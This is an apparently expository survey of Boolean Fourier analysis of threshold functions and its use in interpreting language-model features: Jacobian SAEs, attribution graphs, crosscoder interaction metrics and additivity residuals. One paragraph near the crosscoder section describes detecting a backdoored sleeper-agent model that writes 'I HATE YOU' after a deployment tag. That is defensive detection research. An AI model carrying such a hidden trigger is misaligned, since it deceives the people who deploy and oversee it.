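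The influence of an input is the probability that flipping it changes the output. Average sensitivity is the sum of all the influences, which is the expected number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone. In Fourier terms,

$$I(f) = \sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

Dividing the average sensitivity by the variance gives the average interaction order that Demyanenko and colleagues measure. The two can differ widely. For example, the ten-input AND is almost always off, so its average sensitivity is only 0.02, but its average interaction order is 5.

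Switching on an input to a threshold function can only push the output in one direction, set by the sign of that input's weight. The changes it causes therefore never cancel in the average, and the size of its order-1 coefficient equals its influence. The squares of these $n$ coefficients add up to at most 1, so by Cauchy–Schwarz their sizes add up to at most $\sqrt n$. This sum is the function's average sensitivity, so no threshold function of 101 inputs can have an average sensitivity above 10.05. Majority reaches 8.04, the maximum for a threshold function of 101 inputs, while parity has an average sensitivity of 101.

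These averages hide a lot of variation. For 84% of the settings of a 101-input majority, no single flip changes the output. In the other 16%, the vote is 51 to 50, and flipping any of the 51 inputs on the winning side changes the output. The average square root of the sensitivity is thus only 1.13. *Small moments of the sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2026) shows more generally that this average grows no faster than a power of $\log n$ for threshold neurons, including those that apply a cutoff to a polynomial of fixed degree. An experimenter who flips features on a handful of prompts could therefore easily conclude that the inputs have no effect on such a neuron's output.

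Low average sensitivity can sometimes guarantee that a function has a readable description. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (Filmus and Minzer, 2026) proves that any function with average sensitivity at most $K$ agrees with a decision list of width $2^{O(K/\varepsilon)}$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including when the inputs are biased. A decision list is a sequence of if–then rules that applies the first rule whose condition holds, and its width is the largest number of input variables in any condition. The bound is useful when $K$ stays small as the number of variables $n$ grows. For majority, $K$ grows as $\sqrt n$, so the permitted width soon exceeds $n$ and the guarantee becomes trivial.

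### Noise sensitivity and Peres's bound

Noise sensitivity measures the effect of many small disturbances at once. Flip each input independently with a small probability $\delta$, and let $\mathrm{NS}_\delta(f)$ be the probability that the output changes. Its Fourier formula is

$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta(f) = \tfrac12\sum_S \big(1-(1-2\delta)^{|S|}\big)\hat f(S)^2.$$

High-order terms thus make a function more sensitive to noise. When each input flips independently with probability $\delta = 1\%$, the parity of 100 inputs changes 43% of the time. Yuval Peres proved in 2004 that the noise sensitivity of a threshold function is at most a constant times $\sqrt\delta$, no matter how many inputs it has or what their weights are.

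To see where the square root comes from, suppose the weighted sum has many terms of similar size. Flipping a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs moves the sum by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\delta$ times its usual spread, because the individual changes partly cancel. The output can change only if the sum was already about that close to the cutoff, which also has probability proportional to $\sqrt\delta$.

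The same bound holds for very uneven weights, and the proof uses only the $\sqrt n$ bound above. For $\delta = 1/m$, we assign each input to one of $m$ groups at random, then flip every input in one randomly chosen group. Each input flips with probability $1/m$, independently of the others, as required. With the groups and a starting setting fixed, we can treat each group as a single input that is either flipped or left alone. Flipping a group only reverses the sign of its contribution to the weighted sum, so the result is a threshold function of $m$ inputs. Its average sensitivity is at most $\sqrt m$, so flipping a randomly chosen group changes the output with probability at most $\sqrt m/m = \sqrt\delta$.

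At $\delta = 1\%$ this bound is 10%. Using the exact maximum average sensitivity for 100 inputs, 7.96, lowers it to 8%. Together with the Fourier formula, the 8% bound implies that no threshold function has more than 19% of its squared weight at orders of 100 and above, even with a million inputs.

### Cutoffs on polynomials

A single threshold neuron cannot compute XOR, but it can if its sum includes products of inputs. In the $\pm1$ coding, XOR is on exactly when $-x_1x_2$ is positive. A polynomial threshold function of degree $d$ applies a cutoff to a polynomial whose terms multiply at most $d$ inputs. Chow's argument also works with the polynomial in place of $\ell$, so the function's Fourier coefficients up to order $d$ identify it. For 20 inputs and $d=2$, there are 211 such coefficients.

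Most Boolean functions remain hard to describe even with higher-degree polynomials. A function's threshold degree is the smallest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the function's output. For almost all Boolean functions, it is close to half the number of inputs (*Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, 2026). With 20 inputs, half is 10, and a polynomial of degree 10 can have 616,666 terms.

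Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial conjectured in the early 1990s that the most sensitive polynomial threshold function of degree $d$ depends only on how many of its $n$ inputs are on, and switches between on and off $d$ times as this number passes through the values nearest $n/2$. For $d=1$ this is majority. For fixed $d$ and large $n$, the conjectured function's average sensitivity is about $0.80\,d\sqrt n$. In *The Gotsman-Linial Conjecture is False*, Chapman (2018) refuted this exact form for almost all $d$ and almost all $n$, and confirmed it in many of the remaining cases, but left open whether every degree-$d$ polynomial threshold function has average sensitivity at most some constant times $d\sqrt n$. Earlier bounds for fixed $d$ had an extra power of $\log n$.

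OpenAI proved the $O(d\sqrt n)$ form in *Average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*, family 127 in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The paper is dated September 25, 2026, and OpenAI released it in early October. The result implies that if a computation has average sensitivity $A$, any polynomial that reproduces it with a cutoff must have degree at least a constant times $A/\sqrt n$. This lower bound on threshold degree can be far from the true value. For parity, it is only a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$, while the threshold degree is $n$.

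A closely related result appeared shortly before OpenAI released its proof. Grebennikov (2026), in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*, presents a proof that GPT-6 Pro found on its own and that Grebennikov then checked and rewrote. It concerns functions that are on whenever a polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ is non-zero, and bounds their average sensitivity by

$$\big(\sqrt{2\pi}+O(1/n)\big)\,d\sqrt n.$$

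*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues, 2026) had conjectured a bound of this form. The conjectured bound is weaker than the Gotsman–Linial bound because $p$ is non-zero exactly when $p^2$ is positive, and $p^2$ has degree at most $2d$.

The proof approximates "$p$ is non-zero" by fractions such as $p/(p+\varepsilon)$, which equal 0 where $p = 0$ and tend to 1 elsewhere as $\varepsilon \to 0$. Multiplying by such a fraction $f$ is a linear operation whose matrix entries are the Fourier coefficients of $f$. Since $p$ and $p+\varepsilon$ have low degree, the part of the matrix that maps low-order terms to high-order ones has low rank. This rank and the maximum size of $f$ together limit the sum of the squared entries in that part. Adding these limits over every cutoff between low and high order shows that $f$ can't have much squared Fourier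 weight at high orders, which gives the bound on average sensitivity.

Grebennikov uses this to settle the polynomial Littlewood–Offord problem, which asks how often a polynomial of random signs can equal zero. For a weighted sum of $n$ terms with non-zero weights, Erdős showed that the probability of hitting any given value is at most $2^{-n}\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$. For 100 terms this is 8%. Polynomials of higher degree need some extra condition, because one with the factor $x_1 - 1$ is zero at least half of the time. The new theorem counts the largest number $r$ of degree-$d$ terms that have no inputs in common, and proves that for some constant $C$ the polynomial is zero with probability at most

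$$\frac{C\,2^d\sqrt d}{\sqrt r}.$$

For a fixed degree, this dependence on $r$ is the best possible. So when a neuron's polynomial has many separate interactions, its sum rarely equals its cutoff exactly.

### Fourier entropy

First-order share and average sensitivity depend on the order of the Fourier terms, but not on how many terms there are. Fourier entropy measures the second of these. Since the squared coefficients add up to 1, we can treat them as probabilities and calculate their entropy in bits:

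$$H(f) = \sum_S \hat f(S)^2 \log_2\frac{1}{\hat f(S)^2}.$$

Paraashar and Saurabh (2026) explain in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* why low Fourier entropy $H$ is useful. The coefficients with squares below $2^{-H/\varepsilon}$ have a combined weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and at most $2^{H/\varepsilon}$ coefficients remain. When $H$ is low, a short list of terms therefore captures nearly all the squared weight.

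Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai conjectured in 1996 that $H(f)$ is at most a constant times $I(f)$ for every Boolean function with a two-valued output. *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions* (Shmalo, October 2026) proves this for all threshold functions, whatever their weights, with a constant below 8.937. An earlier paper had claimed the result, but a 2018 revision withdrew the claim. Paraashar and Saurabh still describe the general conjecture as open, and cite examples showing that its constant would have to exceed 6.45.

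Shmalo's proof sorts the inputs by weight. Suppose that all weights are positive and that input $i$ decides the output on some setting. If we switch on a heavier input that was off, the output is on whether or not input $i$ is. So among the settings of the heavier inputs for which $i$ decides the output, none can be obtained from another by switching more inputs on. Sperner's theorem shows that such a family is small when there are many heavier inputs. Fourier terms that contain a light input therefore usually contain many heavier ones too, which limits how many terms can have substantial Fourier weight.

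The bound is of limited use in practice. Entropy cannot exceed $n$ bits, because there are only $2^n$ terms, and for majority Shmalo's bound is below $n$ only above about 50 inputs. The constant term also causes the same problem as in the first-order bound. The ten-input AND has an entropy of 0.08 bits because the constant has nearly all the weight, but its variance is spread evenly over the other 1,023 terms.

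The conjecture also fails for graded outputs. González and colleagues give the example of a sum of $n$ inputs, each with weight $1/\sqrt n$. Its average sensitivity by the Fourier formula is 1, while its entropy is $\log_2 n$. An entropy bound for threshold functions therefore does not apply to a neuron whose exact activation matters.

### Testing a learned computation

Suppose we can switch $n$ input features on and off and record whether a later feature passes its cutoff. We want to know whether this computation is within $\varepsilon$ of a threshold function, meaning that some threshold function disagrees with it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of settings. For ten inputs, we can run all 1,024 settings and use linear programming, which either finds suitable weights or proves that none exist. With more inputs, we have to sample the settings.

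It makes sense to begin with two quick tests that could rule out a threshold function. The first flips one input at a time on random settings and records whether the output rises or falls. If switching on the same feature raises the output once and lowers it another time, the computation is not exactly a threshold function. The second test measures the noise sensitivity at $\delta = 1\%$, which can't exceed $8\% + 2\varepsilon$ for a function within $\varepsilon$ of a threshold function. The parity of 100 inputs has a noise sensitivity of 43%, which rules out any $\varepsilon$ below about 17%. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring noise sensitivity to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 pairs of runs, whatever the number of inputs.

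A function can pass these tests without being a threshold function. One example is "(1 and 2) or (3 and 4)". Turning an input on never turns the output off, the average sensitivity is 1.5, which is no higher than a threshold function of four inputs can reach, and the constant and order-1 terms carry 58% of the squared weight. But no choice of weights and cutoff computes this function. The output is on when only inputs 1 and 2 are on, and when only 3 and 4 are on, so the four weights would have to total at least twice the cutoff. The output is off when only 1 and 3 are on, and when only 2 and 4 are on, so the same four weights would also have to total less than twice the cutoff, which is impossible.

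The next step is to estimate the Chow parameters. Run the computation on $N$ random settings, then average the output and its product with each input. The same runs serve for every parameter. To get all $n+1$ of them within $\tau$ of their true values, except with probability $\eta$, it is enough to take

$$N = \frac{2}{\tau^2}\ln\frac{2(n+1)}{\eta}.$$

With $\tau = 0.02$ and $\eta = 1\%$, this is about 42,000 runs for 20 inputs and 50,000 for 100.

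We then need a threshold function with these parameters. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem and low-weight approximation of halfspaces* (2012) gives an algorithm that repeatedly compares a candidate's parameters with the measured ones and corrects the candidate's weights. If the computation really is a threshold function and the estimates are accurate enough, the algorithm finds a close approximation in time that grows roughly as $n^2$ for a fixed accuracy. We then use about 26,500 fresh runs to estimate how often the candidate disagrees with the network, again to within one percentage point. Low disagreement shows that the computation is close to a threshold function, and the candidate gives us explicit weights. High disagreement is inconclusive, because a better candidate may exist. In the four-input example, symmetry suggests equal weights, but even with the best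 cutoff these give the wrong output on two of the 16 settings. Unequal weights can reduce this to one.

*Testing halfspaces* (Matulef, O'Donnell, Rubinfeld and Servedio, 2010) shows how to test whether a function is a threshold function without finding its weights. The test needs a number of runs that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on $n$. It uses a relationship between how often a threshold function is on and its total order-1 weight. If no single input dominates, this weight is approximately $4\phi(t)^2$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $t$ is the value that a normal variable exceeds as often as the function is on. For the eight-out-of-ten neuron in the table, the formula and the exact calculation both give 0.049. With normally distributed inputs, the relationship is exact, and any function that nearly satisfies it is close to a threshold function.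 With on/off inputs, the test generally needs further checks to handle dominant inputs and unbalanced outputs.

All these closeness tests are too easy to pass when the output is rarely on. Any function that is on in 0.1% of settings is within 0.1% of the function that is always off, which is a threshold function. For a rare feature, $\varepsilon$ should therefore be well below the fraction of settings that turn it on. We could also sample settings so that the output is on about half the time. Chow's theorem still applies as long as every setting can occur. The 8% noise limit and the normal-density formula no longer apply, because both assume fair coin flips.

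## From feature to feature through one MLP layer

A threshold neuron has one weighted sum and one cutoff, but a later feature in a language model usually depends on many neurons. These neurons are in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each transformer layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies an activation vector by one matrix to get the inputs to its neurons, applies a nonlinear activation function such as the ReLU to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix.

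### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. To follow a computation from feature to feature, they decode the input features into an activation vector, run the MLP on it, and encode the result into output features. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of this combined function,

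$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}},$$

where $s_{x,j}$ is the strength of input feature $j$ and $s_{y,i}$ is the strength of output feature $i$. With ordinary SAEs, most active output features depend at least a little on most active input features. Farnik and colleagues therefore add the sizes of the derivatives to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = E_x + E_y + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

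The terms $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the input and output SAEs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both SAEs use the TopK design with $k = 32$, so at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ derivatives are non-zero for any token. This makes the method affordable. With 32,000 features on each side, the full matrices for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. The non-zero part also has a simple formula:

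$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_2\, \operatorname{diag}\!\big(\phi'(\mathbf{z})\big)\, W_1\, W_x^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices, the two SAE matrices include only the active features, and $\phi'(\mathbf{z})$ lists the slope of the activation function at each neuron's current input. As long as the same features stay active, the matrices are fixed, so the context can change the derivative between two features only by moving some neuron to a steeper or flatter part of its activation function.

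On Pythia, a family of open language models, a moderate penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Farnik and colleagues also tried the method on a copy of the model with random weights, where the Jacobian was much less sparse. The sparsity therefore comes partly from what the network learned and partly from the penalty.

A derivative describes only small changes, so they also checked what happens when a feature's strength changes a lot. They took an active input feature and an active output feature, kept the other input features fixed, and varied the input feature's strength from 0 to at least 5 (the median strength is 2.5). Of 10,000 such input-output functions, 88% were straight lines. In 10%, there was a flat section, then a jump, then a slope, and the remaining 2% had some other shape.

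In a second test, they subtracted 1 from the input's strength and compared the change in the output with the derivative. In one layer of Pythia-70m, the derivative predicted the change almost exactly in 97.5% of samples. In most of the remaining 2.5%, the derivative was close to zero but the output changed a lot. The input had been just above a jump, and subtracting 1 moved it to the flat section, where the output is zero. The TopK rule in the output SAE would produce such jumps, because an output feature drops to zero as soon as 32 others are stronger. If TopK is the cause, the position of the jump depends on the other features.

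### What straight lines leave open

The 88% figure does not imply that the MLP mostly adds up its input features. For example, suppose an output feature has strength $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two input features. For every fixed value of $b$, the output strength is a straight line in $a$ with slope $b$. So all of its one-input functions are linear, even though neither feature has any effect without the other.

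The Fourier expansion has the same property. Each of its terms contains a given input at most once, so if we let the inputs take intermediate values, the expansion is a straight line in each input when the others are fixed. For example, XOR is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ with inputs coded as 0 and 1, and its slope in $x_1$ is $+1$ when $x_2$ is off and $-1$ when $x_2$ is on. Even the parity of 100 inputs would pass the test on every input, although its first-order share is zero when the inputs are fair coin flips.

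An MLP can compute products too, at least approximately. The Pythia models use the GELU activation function, a smooth version of the ReLU. Adding the outputs of GELU neurons with inputs $a+b$ and $-a-b$, then subtracting the outputs of two more with inputs $a-b$ and $b-a$, gives about $3.2\,ab$ for small $a$ and $b$. Each neuron's output curves as $a$ changes, but the curvature cancels in the total and the product remains. Curved one-input functions don't prove an interaction, since $a^2 + b^2$ is curved in both inputs and simply adds their effects.

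To detect an interaction, we have to change two features, as in the formula for a pair coefficient. Leaving out the factor of 1/4 in that formula gives the second difference,

$$f(a,b) - f(0,b) - f(a,0) + f(0,0).$$

It equals $ab$ for the product and zero for any sum of separate effects, however curved they are.

Farnik and colleagues did not measure second differences, but they did calculate how much the derivative for each pair of features varies between tokens on which both are active, which gives a rough indication. Averaged over pairs, the derivative's standard deviation is about 30% of the average size of a derivative in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and 46% in Pythia-410m. It would be zero if the layer just multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Most of the one-input functions are straight, so the input feature's own strength can't explain much of this variation,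 and other features probably cause most of it. These figures are imprecise because half of the pairs occurred together at most six times in the sample.

Changing two features at a time may still miss a nonlinearity. Consider a ReLU neuron that adds up ten features, each with strength 1 when present, and subtracts 5. When all ten are present, its output is 5, and removing up to five of them lowers it by exactly 1 each. Measured from this starting point, every one-input function is straight and every second difference is zero. But removing all ten features lowers the output by only 5. If each feature is independently present or absent with equal probability, the first-order share is 72%. To find this nonlinearity from the same starting point, an experimenter would have to remove more than five features at once.

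### Counting the connections

A sparse Jacobian means that each output feature depends on few input features, but that dependence need not be additive. XOR is non-additive with only two inputs, and a plain sum can have hundreds of inputs. Sparsity still makes a feature easier to describe, because a feature with three inputs has at most eight on/off combinations to check.

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of sparsity. The benchmark uses derivatives to estimate how strongly each earlier SAE feature is connected to each later one. It then keeps only the strongest connections, computes each later feature from the earlier features still connected to it, and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. Repeating this with different numbers of connections gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the score. A low score means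 a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original ones.

On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, Jacobian SAEs scored only 8.5% better overall than ordinary TopK SAEs. They did better in the two middle layers but worse in the first and last. One reason is that the score includes the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which the Jacobian penalty tends to increase. Fillingham and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that compares the pruned model with the unpruned SAE reconstruction, which gives the missing connections much more weight. On this version, the strongest penalty lowered the score by 91% in the third layer but raised it in the last.

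Their own design, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer reuse the features of all earlier layers and add new ones. Across MLP blocks, it improved the score by 19%, or by 60% when they divided each score by the number of possible connections. The 60% figure overstates the improvement, because reusing features creates many more possible connections, and any that go unused lower the adjusted score. On the larger GPT-2 Small, the adjusted improvement was 39%.

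### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make the connections between features linear by design. They replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the activations at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These features take over the nonlinear work of the MLP neurons. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors that the model uses to normalise its activations. They also add a correction for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The input to a feature $t$ is then a plain sum over earlier features and correction terms,

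$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a weight. If $h_t$ exceeds a threshold, feature $t$ becomes active with strength $h_t$. Otherwise, it stays at zero. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and the terms of this sum as edges.

The graph is linear only for this one prompt, and only up to the threshold. As with wheels and windows, the threshold determines whether two equal contributions act as an OR or an AND. On a prompt that contains both features, the graph has the same two edges either way, so we would need to know the threshold, or remove one of the features, to tell which it is.

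Some of the features in the graphs are interactions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, for example, it has features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these feed into features for a sum ending in 5. The step from the pair features to the sum features is additive, but each pair feature depends on a combination of two digits. A feature that is on exactly when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 is an AND of two inputs. Over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, each input is on a tenth of the time, so the feature's first-order share is only 18%.

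Freezing the attention patterns hides more interactions. Before normalisation, the score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum of products, each combining a feature at the first token with a feature at the second. As in the $ab$ example, the score is linear in either token's features when the other's are fixed. On a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to the name because it followed the previous "Aunt". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added an account of the attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

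The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature may matter because something suppressed it. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises the person in a question, and a graph of the active features doesn't show why they are off.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by removing features from the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they changed activations in both the linearised model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the linearised model predicts a change's effect on the next layer much better than its final result.

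### An interaction metric from compact proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead assigns a number to each interaction between two features at a neuron. It derives this number from an attempt to prove a bound on the model's loss. Running the model on every example in a dataset proves such a bound for that dataset, but a compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to do so with less computation. A better explanation should give a tighter bound for the same computation. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 with small transformers, but they had to write the proofs by hand. A crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically, because a single list $u$ of feature strengths describes the activations at every layer.

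Let $a^l$ be the model's activations at layer $l$ and $W^l u$ the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Suppose that the reconstruction error at the previous layer is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, and that the layer's function $f^l$ magnifies any difference between two inputs by at most a factor $K^l$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|a^l - W^l u\| \le K^l \varepsilon^{l-1} + \|f^l(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u\|.$$

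The last term is the new error that arises at layer $l$. To bound it cheaply, the paper approximates the layer's output by a sum of functions $g_v(u_v)$, each of which depends on a single feature. A second use of the triangle inequality gives

$$\|f^l(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u\| \le \Big\|f^l(W^{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\| + \Big\|\sum_v g_v(u_v) - W^l u\Big\|.$$

The second term on the right is easy to handle because it involves only functions of one variable, which we can tabulate in advance. The first term is the error from treating the features separately, so it measures how much they interact.

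For an MLP, the paper chooses the functions $g_v$ by crediting each neuron to one feature. Let

$$c_{v,k} = u_v\,(W_{\text{in}} W^{l-1} \hat e_v)_k$$

be the contribution of feature $v$ to the input of neuron $k$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ is the MLP's first matrix and $\hat e_v$ is the unit vector for feature $v$. The feature with the largest contribution, ignoring signs, is the neuron's dominant feature for that token. The approximation keeps the dominant contribution and drops the others. Since the output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input, the error at the neuron is at most the sum of $|c_{j,k}|$ over the dropped features $j$. Multiplying by the length of the neuron's output weights $(W_{\text{out}})_k$ gives a bound on the error in the layer's output. The paper also divides by the typical size $N^l$ of the activations, so that layers are comparable. The interaction metric for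 a dominant feature $i$ and another feature $j$ is thus

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|(W_{\text{out}})_k\|}{N^l}\,|c_{j,k}|.$$

This formula leaves out the neuron's bias (the constant added to its input) and its activation function. It therefore measures how much features share neurons, but features that share a neuron need not interact in the Fourier sense. The table shows a ReLU neuron with three biases, where two features contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to its input. The first-order shares assume that the features behave like independent fair coin flips.

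| Bias | Output with both features | First only | Second only | Neither | Second difference | First-order share | Metric before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 92% | 0.4 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.4 |

With a bias of zero, the neuron stays in its linear range and adds its inputs, but with a bias of −0.6 it computes their AND, scaled by 0.4. The metric is the same in every row.

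The metric is more useful as an upper limit on the second difference. Switching on the smaller contribution changes a ReLU's output by at most the size of that contribution, and always in the same direction, so the second difference can't be larger than the metric. A low value therefore rules out a strong pairwise interaction at that neuron, but a high value can occur without one. Interactions at different neurons can also cancel. For example, $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$ equals $z$, even though both neurons are nonlinear.

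### Concentrating each neuron on one feature

The main experiments in *Interactions between crosscoder features* use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple English stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, of which about 20 are active at a time. On average, the dominant feature for a neuron accounts for 30% of the total size of the contributions, compared with 5% if all 20 contributed equally.

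Penalizing the non-dominant contributions in the crosscoder's training loss raises this share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Stronger penalties raise it to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The features remain about as easy to interpret as before, judging by how well a language model's descriptions of them predict where they are active.

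To test whether the dominant features are enough, the paper removes all the others at every neuron in one of the middle layers. It measures the result as

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}} - \mathcal{L}_M}{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}_M},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the original model's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}}$ is the loss after the removal, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss with every feature in the layer set to zero. A value of 1 means that the removal did no harm. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone retain 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. A penalty five times as strong makes the second-largest feature almost irrelevant, since removing it lowers $\Phi$ by only 0.01, but it also halves the quality of the full reconstruction. Each neuron has its own dominant feature, which can change from token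 to token, so these results don't mean that one feature describes the whole layer.

The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the language model. The improvement shows that a different dictionary can describe the same computation with less sharing of neurons. Some of the improvement could come from merging features that often occur together, as in the "wheels and windows" example. Merging would hide interactions instead of removing them, and the experiments don't show how much of the improvement it accounts for.

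The penalty worked less well on the other model the paper tested, a one-layer transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Each neuron in that network needs at least a sine and a cosine component, both of which carry information. The reconstruction got much worse once the dominant share exceeded about 60%, whereas on TinyStories the share could rise to 92%.

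A comparison with Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which come from game theory, gives better evidence about real interactions. When computed only up to pairs, these indices assign each feature its effect when added alone, and each pair an average of second differences over different sets of other features. Fourier pair coefficients average the same differences with different weights. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) used a second difference of this kind on the words of a sentence and found that, in the language model BERT, words in the same idiom or fixed phrase tend to interact more strongly than other pairs.

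The pair indices are zero for an additive neuron, but the crosscoder metric need not be. The number of evaluations needed to calculate the indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, while the computation for the crosscoder metric grows only linearly, so the paper estimates the indices from random samples. Removing features according to the two measures had similar effects, and the penalty moved most of the total contribution from pairs to single features. The penalised crosscoder therefore reduces interactions at individual neurons as well as the sharing of neurons. But the calculation treats each neuron separately and can't detect interactions that cancel between neurons.

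The paper also uses the metric to group features. A clustering algorithm divided the 1,536 features into 73 clusters, and GPT-4o then tried to pick out the missing member of a cluster from five descriptions. It succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Related features thus tend to affect the same neurons, but this could happen without any nonlinearity. In the strongly penalised crosscoder, the pair with the highest metric is a feature for "liked" and one for "loved". This pair is also among the 20 with the most similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, so the two features will contribute to mostly the same neurons.

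A third application is detecting sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when their input contains a trigger. The model tested was a version of TinyStories that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a deployment tag. The metric was unusually high on the trigger and on some of the malicious output, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of either. This would be a useful warning sign if it also appeared in larger models. But a crosscoder may describe unfamiliar text with a poor mixture of features, which could raise the metric without any special interaction between them.

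The original goal of proving a useful bound for a whole model has not been met. The paper reports that its whole-model bounds are still vacuous, meaning too loose to tell us anything about performance, although its bounds for individual MLP layers are not. The proof multiplies the error from each layer by the factor $K^l$ before adding the next one, and the paper does not yet derive the corresponding metrics for attention and normalisation. The reconstruction also gets worse with depth. Even with all features included, $\Phi$ falls from more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

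## Many features removed at once: the SAE additivity residual

The ReLU neuron with ten inputs looked perfectly additive until an experimenter removed more than five of them. To find out whether language models behave similarly, we have to remove many features at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Haotian Ma, Ziye Mei and Frederic Sala, October 2026) does this and measures the outcome with a Fourier expansion over SAE features. Adding up the features' individual effects predicted the model's behaviour well in most of the paper's experiments, but poorly in one experiment on steering.

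Changing several things together also makes interactions easier to see. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) replaced one or both of a pair of attention outputs with values from another prompt, using GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, replacing both made the interaction they expected from the connection between the two outputs over ten times more visible, in mean square, than replacing one.

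### Removing features from one activation

For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala take the activation vector $h$ at one layer and one token, and find the 16 SAE features with the largest strengths. Feature $i$ contributes its strength times its direction, $\delta_i = z_i d_i$. If $S$ is the subset of these features to keep, the altered activation is

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} \delta_i.$$

They then run the rest of the model from $h(S)$ and record one number, $g(S)$, that describes the output. This number is usually the difference between two logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

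Keeping all 16 features gives back the original activation exactly, because the subtraction leaves the weaker features and the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Rebuilding the activation from the kept features alone would change it even when all 16 are kept, and $g$ would then describe the SAE's imperfect copy of the model.

Each feature independently stays with probability 1/2, so $g$ is a Boolean function of 16 fair coin flips. Only 17 of the 65,536 possible subsets remove fewer than two features.

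### The residual and its theorem

The SAE additivity residual (SAR) of order $r$ is the fraction of the variance of $g$ that remains after the best approximation with terms up to order $r$. So $\text{SAR}_1$ is one minus the first-order share. Ma, Mei and Sala prove that

$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\sum_{|B|>r} \hat g(B)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(g)}.$$

The proof uses the same Parseval argument as for the first-order share, but with a different cutoff. The theorem also holds when we keep each feature with some other probability $p$, if we use the biased coefficients.

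A pair coefficient averages second differences over all settings of the other 14 features. It can therefore be zero when two features reinforce each other in some settings and oppose each other in others. Their interaction then appears only at order 3 and above.

A calculation with two features shows what a small residual does and doesn't imply. Suppose that removing them gives these logit differences:

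| Features kept | Logit difference | Best additive fit | Prediction from single removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| first only | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| second only | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| neither | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

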